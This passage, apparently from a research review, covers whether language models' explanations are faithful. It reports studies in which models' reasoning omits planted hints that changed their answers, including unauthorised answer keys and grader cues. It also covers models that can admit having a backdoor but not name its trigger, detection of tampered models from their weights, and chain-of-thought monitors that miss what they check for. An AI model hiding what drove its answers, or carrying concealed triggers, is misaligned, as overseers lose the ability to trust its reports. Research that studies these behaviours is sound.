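| Method | Accuracy on 10,000 test images |
|---|---|
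| Weights written by Astra, average of three attempts | 49.6% |
| Comparison with the average image of each digit | 82.0% |
| The same type of network, trained on 60,000 images | 96.7% |

The first layer of Astra's networks detects strokes, bars and the insides of loops, and the second compares these features with several hand-designed versions of each digit. The networks recognised most 0s and 1s but only about a fifth of the 9s. Astra did equally well when the task was to recognise digits turned on their side, so it was not recalling an existing network.

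The result suggests, but does not prove, that part of this skill has no short program. Astra never saw the images, while the other two methods used them. Its score of 49.6 per cent measures how much of the skill can be captured by writing down, in one attempt, general knowledge of what digits look like. A programmer with the images and a week to work would surely do better.

The middle row of the table is more informative. Its program has a single instruction, which is to choose the digit whose average image is closest. But it also needs the ten average images, which at 784 pixels each come to 7,840 numbers. The program is explicit, portable and easy to understand, but hardly any of it is logic. The trained network gets a further 15 per cent of the images right, and the experiment doesn't show whether those gains come from rules someone could state or from thousands of small adjustments to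 particular strokes. If they come from small adjustments, a complete account of the network would be mostly a table of numbers, much like its weights.

### Spotting an altered language model

The MIT researchers suggested that language models might one day inspect other models for hidden problems without running them. Goworek and colleagues tried a simple version, in which Astra had to examine the weights of small language models and pick out the one that had been tampered with, without running any code. Astra chose correctly in all 10 runs when the tampering took place throughout training, but in 7 of 10 when it came afterwards and changed the weights only slightly, a result that could easily be luck. In a harder test with small add-on sets of weights, Astra picked the malicious one in 23 of 32 cases, but it did no better than chance with a different kind of malicious add-on.

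None of Astra's answers in these tests described what the alteration made the model do. Even the 10 correct answers relied on traces that were probably a side effect of the tampering, but treated them as the cause. An inspector could use such a result to decide which model to examine more closely, but not to learn what the model would do.

Kundu found that Claude identified the flattering model from its weights in all six runs. Astra had failed in all four of its runs. Claude had Python and the models' vocabulary, and it only had to choose between two models, without writing out how either one decides when to flatter.

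*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested several language models on 42 tasks that involved reading, writing and repairing the weights of networks with up to 7 billion weights. The best models could read small networks and write working controllers without running them. They could not yet repair language models, and could not tell impossible edits from merely difficult ones.

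## What models' explanations leave out

Asking a language model to explain its answer is much easier than reading its weights, and many models write out a chain of thought without being asked. To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers change one thing in the question, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions the change.

### Planting a reason and looking for it

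Suppose a researcher asks a model which planet has the most known moons, and it correctly answers Saturn. The researcher then repeats the question, adding that a Stanford astronomy professor believes the answer is Jupiter. This time the model answers Jupiter and explains that Jupiter's enormous mass lets it hold on to many moons. That is true of Jupiter, but it doesn't explain why the model changed its answer. The explanation leaves out the professor's opinion, which was the only difference between the two questions.

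A model's answers can also vary from run to run, so a single switch might be chance. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, ask each question four more times without the suggestion. If Jupiter comes up at most once in those runs, they count the suggestion as influential. If it comes up three or four times, the model would have answered Jupiter anyway, and an explanation that credits the professor is also wrong. They don't score cases where it comes up twice.

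Researchers can run the test without access to the weights, but it can only detect when an explanation omits something they planted. An explanation that mentions the professor may still leave out everything else that influenced the model's answer.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) hid a bias in the prompt, for example by arranging the answers to some sample questions in a pattern. The model's answers followed the bias, but its chain of thought gave other reasons, according to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits Turpin and colleagues with introducing this kind of test.

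Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the test to *reasoning models*, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. They added six kinds of hint to exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning text acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Young also reports that when further training made a model exploit hints more often, its reasoning text mentioned them in under 2 per cent of cases.

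Young repeated the experiment on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Young counted disclosures of the hint in two ways. In the stricter count, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning text presented the answer as depending on the hint. The looser count accepted any text that contained certain keywords, and three other models voted on the texts without them.

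| Hint | Disclosed, stricter count | Disclosed, looser count |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key appears in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

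The sixth hint moved the wrong answer to the top of the list. It rarely changed a model's choice, so Young left it out of this comparison.

The large gap between the two counts for the professor suggests that the reasoning text usually mentions the professor but often then presents the answer as the model's own conclusion. That is enough disclosure for a reader checking whether the hint played any part, but not for one who wants to know whether the model would have reached the answer without it.

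Models also differed widely in how often they acknowledged the hint, from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale on the stricter count. Size explained very little of this, since two models with 32 billion weights each scored 56.3 and 81.0 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young used blunter hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed between the studies. A disclosure rate therefore means little unless the reader knows how the hint was worded and what counted as acknowledgement.

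Reasoning texts mentioned hints involving rule-breaking information most often and hints involving social pressure least often. Young cites a similar result from Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. Whether an explanation mentions a factor seems to depend partly on how objectionable the factor is, not only on how much it affected the answer.

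### Rates on the newest models

Disclosure is much rarer in a model's final answer, which is the part most people read. Searching for keywords alone, Young found an acknowledgement in about 87.5 per cent of reasoning texts and 28.6 per cent of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young takes this gap as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement, but it may reflect brevity, since a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning.

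Zhou and colleagues tested eleven commercial models on 1,708 questions in which the user suggested an answer but said they were unsure of it. Each model was told to end its answer with a line naming any supplied information that the answer depended on, or "none", so brevity cannot explain the results. The table gives seven of them. The score in the last column is the average of the share of influential suggestions that the model named and the share of non-influential suggestions that it left unnamed. Random guessing would score 50.

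| Model | Named the suggestion when it was influential | Named it when it was not | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 62 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% | 53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 50 |

GPT-5 mini has the highest disclosure rate but one of the lowest scores, because it named the suggestion almost as often when the suggestion made no difference as when it did. Most of the other models nearly always wrote "none". In both cases, the user learns very little from the line. Zhou and colleagues got better scores from smaller models by training them for this task.

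In this test, suggestions seldom changed these models' answers. A wrong suggestion was influential in at most 5.9 per cent of trivia questions and 11.8 per cent of questions about common misconceptions. The results for Claude Opus 5.5 rest on 126 influential cases. When a suggestion did change an answer, the user usually could not tell.

How often a model discloses one kind of information also poorly predicts how often it discloses another. Gemini 3.1 Pro named an influential answer key in its standing instructions 92 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for a user's suggestion. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 reasoning models and found that disclosure depends on where a cue appears, even when its wording stays the same. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), four commercial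 models made decisions such as whether to halt a deployment. Their explanations left out some changes to the case that had substantially altered their decisions, though changed numbers are easier to name than changed prose.

Small models can also omit a cue's influence from almost all their explanations. According to *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a cue naming a wrong answer made small open models choose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Three of the four models tested attributed their answers to the cue in under 2 per cent of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4 per cent.

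No comparable figures exist for the reasoning text of all the leading models, partly because developers often show outsiders only a summary of it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and that Anthropic and OpenAI test in different ways. On the evidence so far, recent reasoning texts disclose a blunt hint somewhere between 40% and 90% of the time, and most commercial models' final answers disclose a user's suggestion in fewer than a third of the cases where it affected the answer.

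### How Claude added 36 and 59

A planted hint can show that an explanation leaves out an outside influence, but checking whether the explanation describes the model's own steps requires examining the model's internal computations. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked it for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

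Lindsey and colleagues found two calculations running in parallel in the model. One estimated the result at roughly 92 by adding something near 36 to something near 60. The other used only the last digits, relying on a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The researchers found the same parts active when they traced the answer within the conversation that contained Claude's explanation.

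A single unit in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things. To get this account, the researchers therefore first trained a *replacement model* to imitate Claude's layers of units using 30 million *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. A person can often label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. For one prompt, the researchers then traced which features influenced other features and the answer, removed the weak connections, and grouped related features by hand. The resulting *attribution graph* describes the replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about Claude.

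The researchers tested such hypotheses by changing features in Claude itself. For example, the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is also active when Claude completes a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume appeared in 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When they replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which ends in the same digit as 9 plus 9.

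The account is far from complete. The replacement model doesn't reproduce Claude's activations exactly, and the graph marks the difference as error without explaining it. The replacement model also copies Claude's attention patterns without explaining them. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. It is fairly certain that Claude's explanation left out two calculations that contributed to the answer, but less certain that the unexplained part contains nothing like carrying.

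Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arises because Claude learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusted its weights until its sums came out right, whereas it learned to explain addition by imitating training text in which people describe how people add. The reply correctly justifies the answer, 95, and is portable, since a child could use it to add other numbers, but it doesn't describe the procedure that the researchers found.

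### Working and commentary

Claude gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have affected the sum. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and the model takes each word of it as input when producing later words. The answer can therefore depend on the chain of thought, which in that case is *working*. If the model would have given the same answer without it, the chain of thought is *commentary*.

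Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model uses its written reasoning by editing that reasoning. In one question, 30 per cent of a population own a television, 24 per cent of those own at least four, and the model must work out what share of the population owns at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2 per cent. The researchers then changed 24 to 20 in the model's reasoning and let it continue. It calculated 6 per cent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 per cent instead. The model was using its written reasoning here, because the mistake affected its answer.

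They also cut the text off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. The last column below is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the cutoff points.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning text | Accuracy with it | Answers changed by cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 28% | 43% | 44% |
| Logic puzzles | 42% | 43% | 26% |
| Exams in 57 subjects | 68% | 71% | 12% |
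| Easy school science | 96% | 96% | 2% |

On easy science questions, the models' answers depended on almost none of the text they wrote. On logic puzzles, the answers often depended on the text even though it hardly improved them.

Two more tests checked whether the text helped in a way readers could not see. Replacing it with rows of dots gave no gain in accuracy, so the benefit did not come just from the extra computation a longer text allows. Rewording it made almost no difference, so the model was probably not hiding information in its choice of words.

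Models can differ in how much their answers to the same question depend on the reasoning they write out. On seven of the eight sets of questions, a model with 13 billion weights changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. In a separate test on addition, models relied more on their written reasoning when the sums were harder, and larger models relied on it less. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) similarly finds that larger models among newer reasoning models depend less on the end of the text, but that models often copy a wrong final value that researchers insert there.

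These results fit an argument that models have to write out their working when a task is hard enough. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence before it produces the next word. If a task needs more steps, the model has to write down an intermediate result and continue from it. *Think Fast* (2026) found that leading models could reliably track data through only five or six steps without writing anything down.

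The number of steps a model can compute without writing text has not grown much, at least by one measure. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of computation in the company's current models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka thinks Astra probably runs its activations through the same layers more than once, which would allow more steps without text, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

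However, depth limits only the steps that must happen in sequence. Claude avoided adding, carrying and adding again by running an estimate and a memorised table in parallel. A model that learns more such shortcuts can do harder tasks without writing out its steps, even if its depth stays the same. OpenAI reports that its latest model's reasoning text is a less dependable record than that of earlier models.

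A model's written reasoning can leave out what a reader is looking for, even when the model needs that reasoning to reach its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports cases where the answer demonstrably depended on the reasoning text, but the text did not reveal the property a monitor was checking for. A model that assesses loans might write out its arithmetic on income and debt because it cannot do the sums otherwise, but give extra weight to a recent move based on a remark in the application without writing that reason down.

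The disclosure rates are also limited as evidence about difficult problems, because most of the hints in those experiments gave the answer away and the model could adopt it without any working. A model that rarely discloses such hints may still depend on every step it writes in a long calculation. Researchers can check those steps by deleting or changing them, but they can check an unwritten reason only if they already suspect it and can remove it from the question.

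## Whether models can report rules they have learned

Hints are easy to plant because they are part of the question, but most of what a model relies on is in its weights. To test whether a model can report a rule stored in its weights, researchers *fine-tune* it (train it further) on examples that all follow a rule but never state it. They then ask the model in a new conversation what the rule is. The researchers know the right answer because they chose the rule, and the model cannot copy the answer because neither the rule nor the examples appear in the conversation.

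### Writing a learned function as code

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on 19 simple functions, each named with six random letters. A typical training example was a few lines of Python that printed a function's value for one whole number between −99 and 98. For a function that divided by 3 and rounded down, the correct output for 19 was 6. Eight of the functions also appeared in examples that combined them with other functions or numbers. The researchers then asked the model to write each function's definition in Python, which it had never done in training.

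The model could define most of the simple functions, but its failures followed no obvious pattern.

| Hidden function | Result when asked for the code |
|---|---|
| x − 1 | Right about 65% of the time |
| x + 5 | No sign of success; often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 |
| 3x + 2 and −5x + 3 | Poor |
| x + 883, in a separate run with large constants | Good |

Random guessing among the 19 definitions would be right about 5 per cent of the time. Treutlein and colleagues do not know why x + 5 was so much harder than x − 1. The wrong answers suggest that the model had learned that the function adds a small number but could not give the exact number. Its success with x + 883 shows that it was not limited to functions it had often seen before, although for x + 883 it also had the additional combined examples that it lacked for x + 5.

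The model probably inferred the rules during training, not when the researchers asked about them. A model without the fine-tuning, given up to 200 examples in its prompt and not allowed to reason in writing, did worse than the fine-tuned one. The same kind of learning worked for facts. After training only on distances and directions between five unnamed cities and places at least 2,000 kilometres away, the model named the right city 56 per cent of the time.

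A model's definition can be correct without describing how the model gets its output, as with Claude's account of carrying the 1. A different problem arose when researchers trained models on flips of a coin that landed heads 80 per cent of the time, but the models learned to predict heads with a probability above 90 per cent. A model that answered "80 per cent" would describe the coin correctly but misdescribe its own behaviour. To test self-reports, researchers therefore have to measure what the model learned as well as what they tried to teach it.

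### Describing a habit

In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) taught models habits instead of functions. They fine-tuned the models on examples of risky or cautious economic decisions, or of conversations that led the user to say a certain word. The examples never described the habit, but the models could often describe it afterwards.

The models may have picked up some of these descriptions from their original training text. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) raises this possibility for a model that was fine-tuned to write insecure code and then called its code insecure. If the original text linked such code with reports of writing dangerous code, fine-tuning on the code could have made those reports more likely too.

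A very small change to a model can give it a habit that it can describe. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports achieving this with a single *rank-1* add-on, which changes a table of weights by multiplying two lists of numbers. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, this means adjusting 16.8 million weights with 8,192 numbers. Adding one fixed list of numbers to the model's activations reproduced the full effect on behaviour. The changes were specific to each domain, which is evidence against models having a general ability to observe themselves. They fit the simpler explanation that fine-tuning changes what a model does and how it describes itself at the same time.

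A model's description of its behaviour can also leave out the condition that triggers it. *Tell me about yourself* tested models with *backdoors*, unusual behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. The models could sometimes report that they had a backdoor, even when the trigger was absent, but they could not normally state the trigger. If a loan model had learned to approve any application containing a certain phrase, an inspector would need to know the phrase.

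### Reporting how much each factor counts

A refused applicant needs more detail than a habit, such as how heavily her debt counted compared with her income. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can give numbers like these. They set up 100 imaginary decision-makers, each of whom made one type of choice. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two condos, and Thor between two refrigerators. The options always differed in the same five attributes, and each decision-maker had an *importance score* for each attribute, drawn at random from −100 to 100. (The researchers call these scores "attribute weights", but they are not weights of the network.)

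The table uses the options from one prompt, a question about which of two central vacuum systems the fictional spy Jason Bourne would prefer. The importance scores are invented. The table shows each difference between the options as a share of the attribute's range, and the ranges are also invented: 700 air watts, 30 decibels, 8 gallons, 40 feet and 20 percentage points.

| Attribute | A | B | A minus B, as a share of the range | Importance score | Contribution |
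|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suction power (air watts) | 597 | 926 | −0.47 | 40 | −18.8 |
| Noise (decibels) | 68 | 65 | 0.10 | −70 | −7.0 |
| Dirt capacity (gallons) | 5 | 3 | 0.25 | 60 | 15.0 |
| Hose reach (feet) | 45 | 31 | 0.35 | −20 | −7.0 |
| Filtration (per cent) | 97 | 95 | 0.10 | 90 | 9.0 |

The contributions add up to −8.8, and a negative total favours B, so Bourne chooses B. Anyone guessing his preferences would probably assume that a longer hose is better. With a hose score of 20 instead of −20, the total would be 5.2 and he would choose A. Random scores often go against common sense like this, so a model cannot report them accurately by guessing what most people want.

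Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, on 50 choices by each decision-maker. The examples gave the options and the choice but never the scores. Each model then made 5,000 new choices, and the researchers calculated which importance scores best explained them. These scores correlated with the planted scores at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship, so the models had learned most of the preferences.

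In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model to imagine making a choice and report only the five scores it would use. They compared its reports with the learned scores because those scores describe what the model actually does.

| Reports compared with the scores behind the model's choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted preferences: reports by the original model, without fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
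| Planted preferences: reports after fine-tuning on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Planted preferences: reports after further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New decision-makers: reports before training on correct reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New decision-makers: reports after training on correct reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first row shows that common sense was almost no help with the planted preferences. For the third row, the researchers trained each model on correct reports for half of the decision-makers and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. The last two rows cover 100 new decision-makers with no planted preferences. To choose a breakfast cereal for Jean Valjean, for example, a model has to rely on its own estimate of what he would like. The models' reports about these choices also improved, although the training had covered only planted preferences.

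The improved reports are useful but far from exact. By a rough calculation that assumes the options differ at random, someone with only the reported scores could predict about two-thirds of the model's choices at a correlation of 0.54 and about three-quarters at 0.74, compared with half by guessing. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.80, from a study with a similar design.

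The result for new decision-makers is harder to interpret than the others. A model's own preferences often agree with common sense, so training could have improved its reports by making it better at estimating what a character would like. Asking a second model to guess the first one's scores would have been a useful comparison. Plunkett and colleagues say they do not know whether their models introspect at all, since learning the preferences may also have taught the models to report them.

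The test was also easier than explaining a real decision because the prompt supplied the form of the rule. The model had to fill in five numbers for five named attributes, whereas someone asking about a real loan model would not know which factors it uses or how it combines them. For a rule this simple, a researcher can also calculate the numbers from the model's choices without asking it for an explanation.

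### Whether a model knows itself better than another model can

An outside observer who has seen enough of a model's behaviour might give the same report as the model, so an accurate report does not show that the model has special knowledge of itself. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested for *privileged access*, meaning that a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can.

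Researchers asked models how they would answer hypothetical prompts. For example, a model might have to give the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". If it would continue with "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The models could not write out any reasoning first. The researchers fine-tuned each model on facts like this about itself, and a second model on the same number of facts about the first.

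| Model whose answers were predicted | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, an open model from Meta | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so one model being more capable does not fully explain the difference. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35 per cent after about 10,000 examples. In another test, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o's predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent, even though the new training contained no questions about the model itself.

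The advantage did not extend to predicting what would change a model's answer, which is knowledge that a causal report requires. Llama correctly predicted whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change its own answer 74.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5 per cent of the time. Models also predicted properties of their longer answers, such as whether a film review they wrote would be positive, no better than always guessing the most common result.

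Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict itself by *self-simulation*, computing its answer internally and then picking out the property it was asked about. That would explain why its predictions fail for long answers, which it cannot compute in one go. It would also limit how useful privileged access is. A model could predict that its answer will be "Fuji" without being able to report why, and anyone who wants the answer can just run the model, as the researchers acknowledge.

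Song and colleagues point out that a model might predict itself better only because the other model is so different from it. A stricter comparison would use a near twin, such as a model with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. They tested 21 open models, including near twins, on pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". For each pair, they measured a model's preference directly from its probabilities,

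log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2),

and then asked the model which sentence was better English. With privileged access, a model's answers should follow its own probabilities more closely than those of its near twin. The researchers found no such advantage. The correlation between answers and probabilities never rose above 0.25, even within the same model. A second experiment, on choosing the next word of a text, also found no advantage.

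These results are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. Song and colleagues did not fine-tune their models to answer questions about themselves, and the models in *Looking Inward* were also poor at predicting their own behavior before fine-tuning. Song and colleagues add that larger commercial models might do better. But GPT-4o and Llama are very different models, so Binder and colleagues' results cannot show whether a fine-tuned model nearly identical to Llama would have predicted Llama's behavior as well as Llama did.

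### Putting activations into words

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for a model's internal states in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They fine-tuned several models to describe features of Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller Llama model. For example, the description of a feature that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might be "city names". Each fine-tuned model received a feature's list of numbers in place of a word in its input, and learned to produce a description that an automated method had already found.

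| Model that writes the description | Agreement with the reference description | Accuracy on whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the model it describes | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, a close relative | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, an unrelated model of similar size | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after matching its activations to the smaller model's | 74.1 | 33.8 |
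| No model: copy the description of the most similar feature in the training data | 58.5 | 38.9 |

For the first column, a language model rated each description out of 100. The second column uses all of the activations at one position in a text instead of a single feature. Another language model predicted from the description how strongly the pattern would appear in various texts. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real values, multiplied by 100.

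Li and colleagues describe the results as evidence for privileged access, because the small Llama model explained itself better than a much larger one did. But a close relative of the small model explained it equally well, which fits Song and colleagues' view that similarity between models is what matters. The larger model also improved greatly once the researchers matched its activations to the smaller model's. The advantage therefore seems to come from using activations in the same way as the model being described, which a different model can also do or partly learn to do.

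The reference descriptions are imperfect. They scored 43.3 on a test of how well descriptions predict the features' activity, slightly below the 45.1 for those Llama 3.1 8B wrote after training. An explainer can inherit mistakes from the method used to train it, and its descriptions cover one feature or one set of activations at a time, not the steps that lead to a decision. Li and colleagues also trained models to predict whether removing part of an input, such as a hint, would change the answer. These predictions are close to causal reports, and models again had an advantage in explaining themselves.

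Llama had to learn to describe its features, but a model may be able to put some activations into words without such training. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for such activations in Claude using a tool called the *Jacobian lens*. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures how activations affect the model's later outputs, averaged over many contexts, and so identifies the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize". Dehaene and Naccache's commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), describes these reportable representations as lying in a band of intermediate layers.

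Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) takes its title from a theory of the brain in which a small part of the brain's activity is available for speech and deliberate reasoning while the rest runs automatically. The paper gives the example of reading. People can describe a plan to go shopping, but not how their brains turn lines on a screen into words. If language models have a similar division, it might explain why Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 left out the two calculations that Lindsey and colleagues found. But a model that can name a concept such as debt may still not be able to say how debt affects a loan decision.

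### Rewarding a model for naming what mattered

Training on correct reports requires someone to work out the correct reports first. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* by turning the planted-hint test into a training method, using an inserted word or phrase as the hint. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model says he did it to be helpful. If the question adds the word "secretly" before "stayed late", the model might instead say he wanted to take credit.

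The model earns a reward of 1 if it mentions an insertion that changed its answer or leaves out one that did not, and 0 otherwise. Training then makes rewarded responses more likely. The researchers measured success by the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. For two models with 8 billion weights each, this correlation rose from near zero to as much as 0.66, and to 0.69 on questions not used in training. For example, if 50 of 100 insertions change the answer, a model that mentions 42 of those and 9 of the others scores 0.66.

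Cheah and colleagues also found that a model can detect an influence on its answer without mentioning it in its explanation. They fine-tuned models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer, and the correlation between these yes-or-no answers and the truth rose above 0.66. But when asked to explain their decisions, the models often failed to mention the insertion. This suggests that models in earlier experiments sometimes left out hints whose influence they could detect.

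Learning to disclose one kind of influence did not reliably help models disclose another. After Llama learned to mention random words, it got somewhat better at mentioning phrases that expressed a user's opinion, but training on those phrases did not help it mention random words. Qwen did not improve on either kind after training on the other.

The reward also counts a word as influential only if it changes the model's choice. Suppose that "secretly" raises the probability that the model says Jordan wanted credit from 10 to 45 per cent. Being helpful remains the more likely answer, so the reward discourages the model from mentioning "secretly" despite its large effect. An explanation that does mention an influential word can still earn the reward if it misdescribes how the word mattered. Cheah and colleagues checked for two other shortcuts, writing shorter explanations and copying large parts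 of the question, and concluded that the models were not exploiting the reward.

Training can also change the decisions a model is supposed to explain. A model would get the full reward if it learned to ignore every inserted word and mention none of them. The trained models did not ignore every insertion, since the correlation could not have risen if insertions had stopped affecting their answers. But they may still have become more faithful partly by changing how they decide.

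## Whether another system can use the explanation

An explanation that misdescribes how a model reached its answer can still help another system find the answer, as Claude's account of carrying the 1 when adding would. Researchers test whether an explanation helps by giving one system's text to another and comparing the second system's answers with and without it.

### Five models with the same reasoning

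Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, exchanged reasoning texts among five open models with between 1.5 billion and 32 billion weights. Their main test used 100 questions from MedCalc-Bench, which presents a patient's notes and asks for a clinical value. A question of this kind might ask for the creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, of a 60-year-old man who weighs 72 kg and has 2 mg of creatinine per decilitre of blood. A standard formula gives

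(140 − 60) × 72 / (72 × 2) = 40 millilitres per minute.

A receiver could copy the 40 from the end of the provider's text. To prevent this, Pal and colleagues had a separate model, o4-mini, delete every sentence that stated the final answer and leave the rest unchanged. They then put the remaining text where the receiver would normally write its own reasoning and asked the receiver for the answer. This method removes only stated answers, so a text may still contain the formula with all the numbers filled in, which leaves the receiver only one calculation to do.

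Pal and colleagues gave several models the same text and measured *consistency*, or how often two of them gave the same answer. Pairs of models agreed on 25 per cent of the medical questions without a shared text and on up to 66 per cent with one. The texts came either from a single model or from an ensemble, in which some models proposed the next short sentence and another picked the one it scored as least surprising.

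Much of this agreement was on wrong answers. The models' average accuracy never exceeded 41 per cent, whichever text they shared, so they agreed on the right answer in at most 41 per cent of cases, and at least 25 of the 66 percentage points were agreement on the same mistake. This should happen if a text passes on a procedure, because a receiver that follows a wrong formula will get the provider's wrong result. But it also makes agreement between models poor evidence that an explanation is correct.

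The table shows each receiver's accuracy on the medical questions after the researchers had removed stated answers.

| Source of the text | Nemotron 1.5B | OpenThinker 7B | GPT-OSS 20B | QwQ 32B | DAPO 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 10% | 18% | 45% | 36% | 38% |
| The receiver itself | 14% | 24% | 43% | 38% | 41% |
| Nemotron | 14% | 15% | 24% | 30% | 34% |
| OpenThinker | 21% | 24% | 26% | 26% | 25% |
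| GPT-OSS | 26% | 44% | 43% | 40% | 44% |
| QwQ | 34% | 37% | 39% | 38% | 37% |
| DAPO | 31% | 40% | 39% | 40% | 41% |

Weak models did much better with texts from strong models, and strong models did much worse with texts from weak ones. GPT-OSS was right 45 per cent of the time with no text but only 24 per cent with Nemotron's, evidently because it followed reasoning worse than its own. Pal and colleagues found no method that improved accuracy for every pair of models.

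The smallest receiver, Nemotron, also relied most on stated answers. With GPT-OSS's complete text, it was right 39 per cent of the time, and this fell to 26 per cent when the researchers removed the answers. The larger receivers' accuracy changed by only a few points in either direction, which could be chance with 100 questions.

The gain was smaller on a second test, in which a model sees five input-output pairs and must state the rule that connects them, such as "find the smallest even number and give its square root". The similarity score for the models' answers rose from 54 to 62 per cent with ensemble texts. The receivers could already see the five examples, so a text had less to add.

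Training a model can make the receivers of its reasoning agree more often without making them more accurate. Pal and colleagues trained two small models on medical calculations, rewarding correct answers, and then gave the models' reasoning to the five receivers. With the first model's reasoning, agreement among the receivers rose from 11 to 39 per cent, but their accuracy stayed at about 30 per cent. With the second model's reasoning, agreement rose from 25 to 46 per cent and accuracy rose from 25 to 44 per cent.

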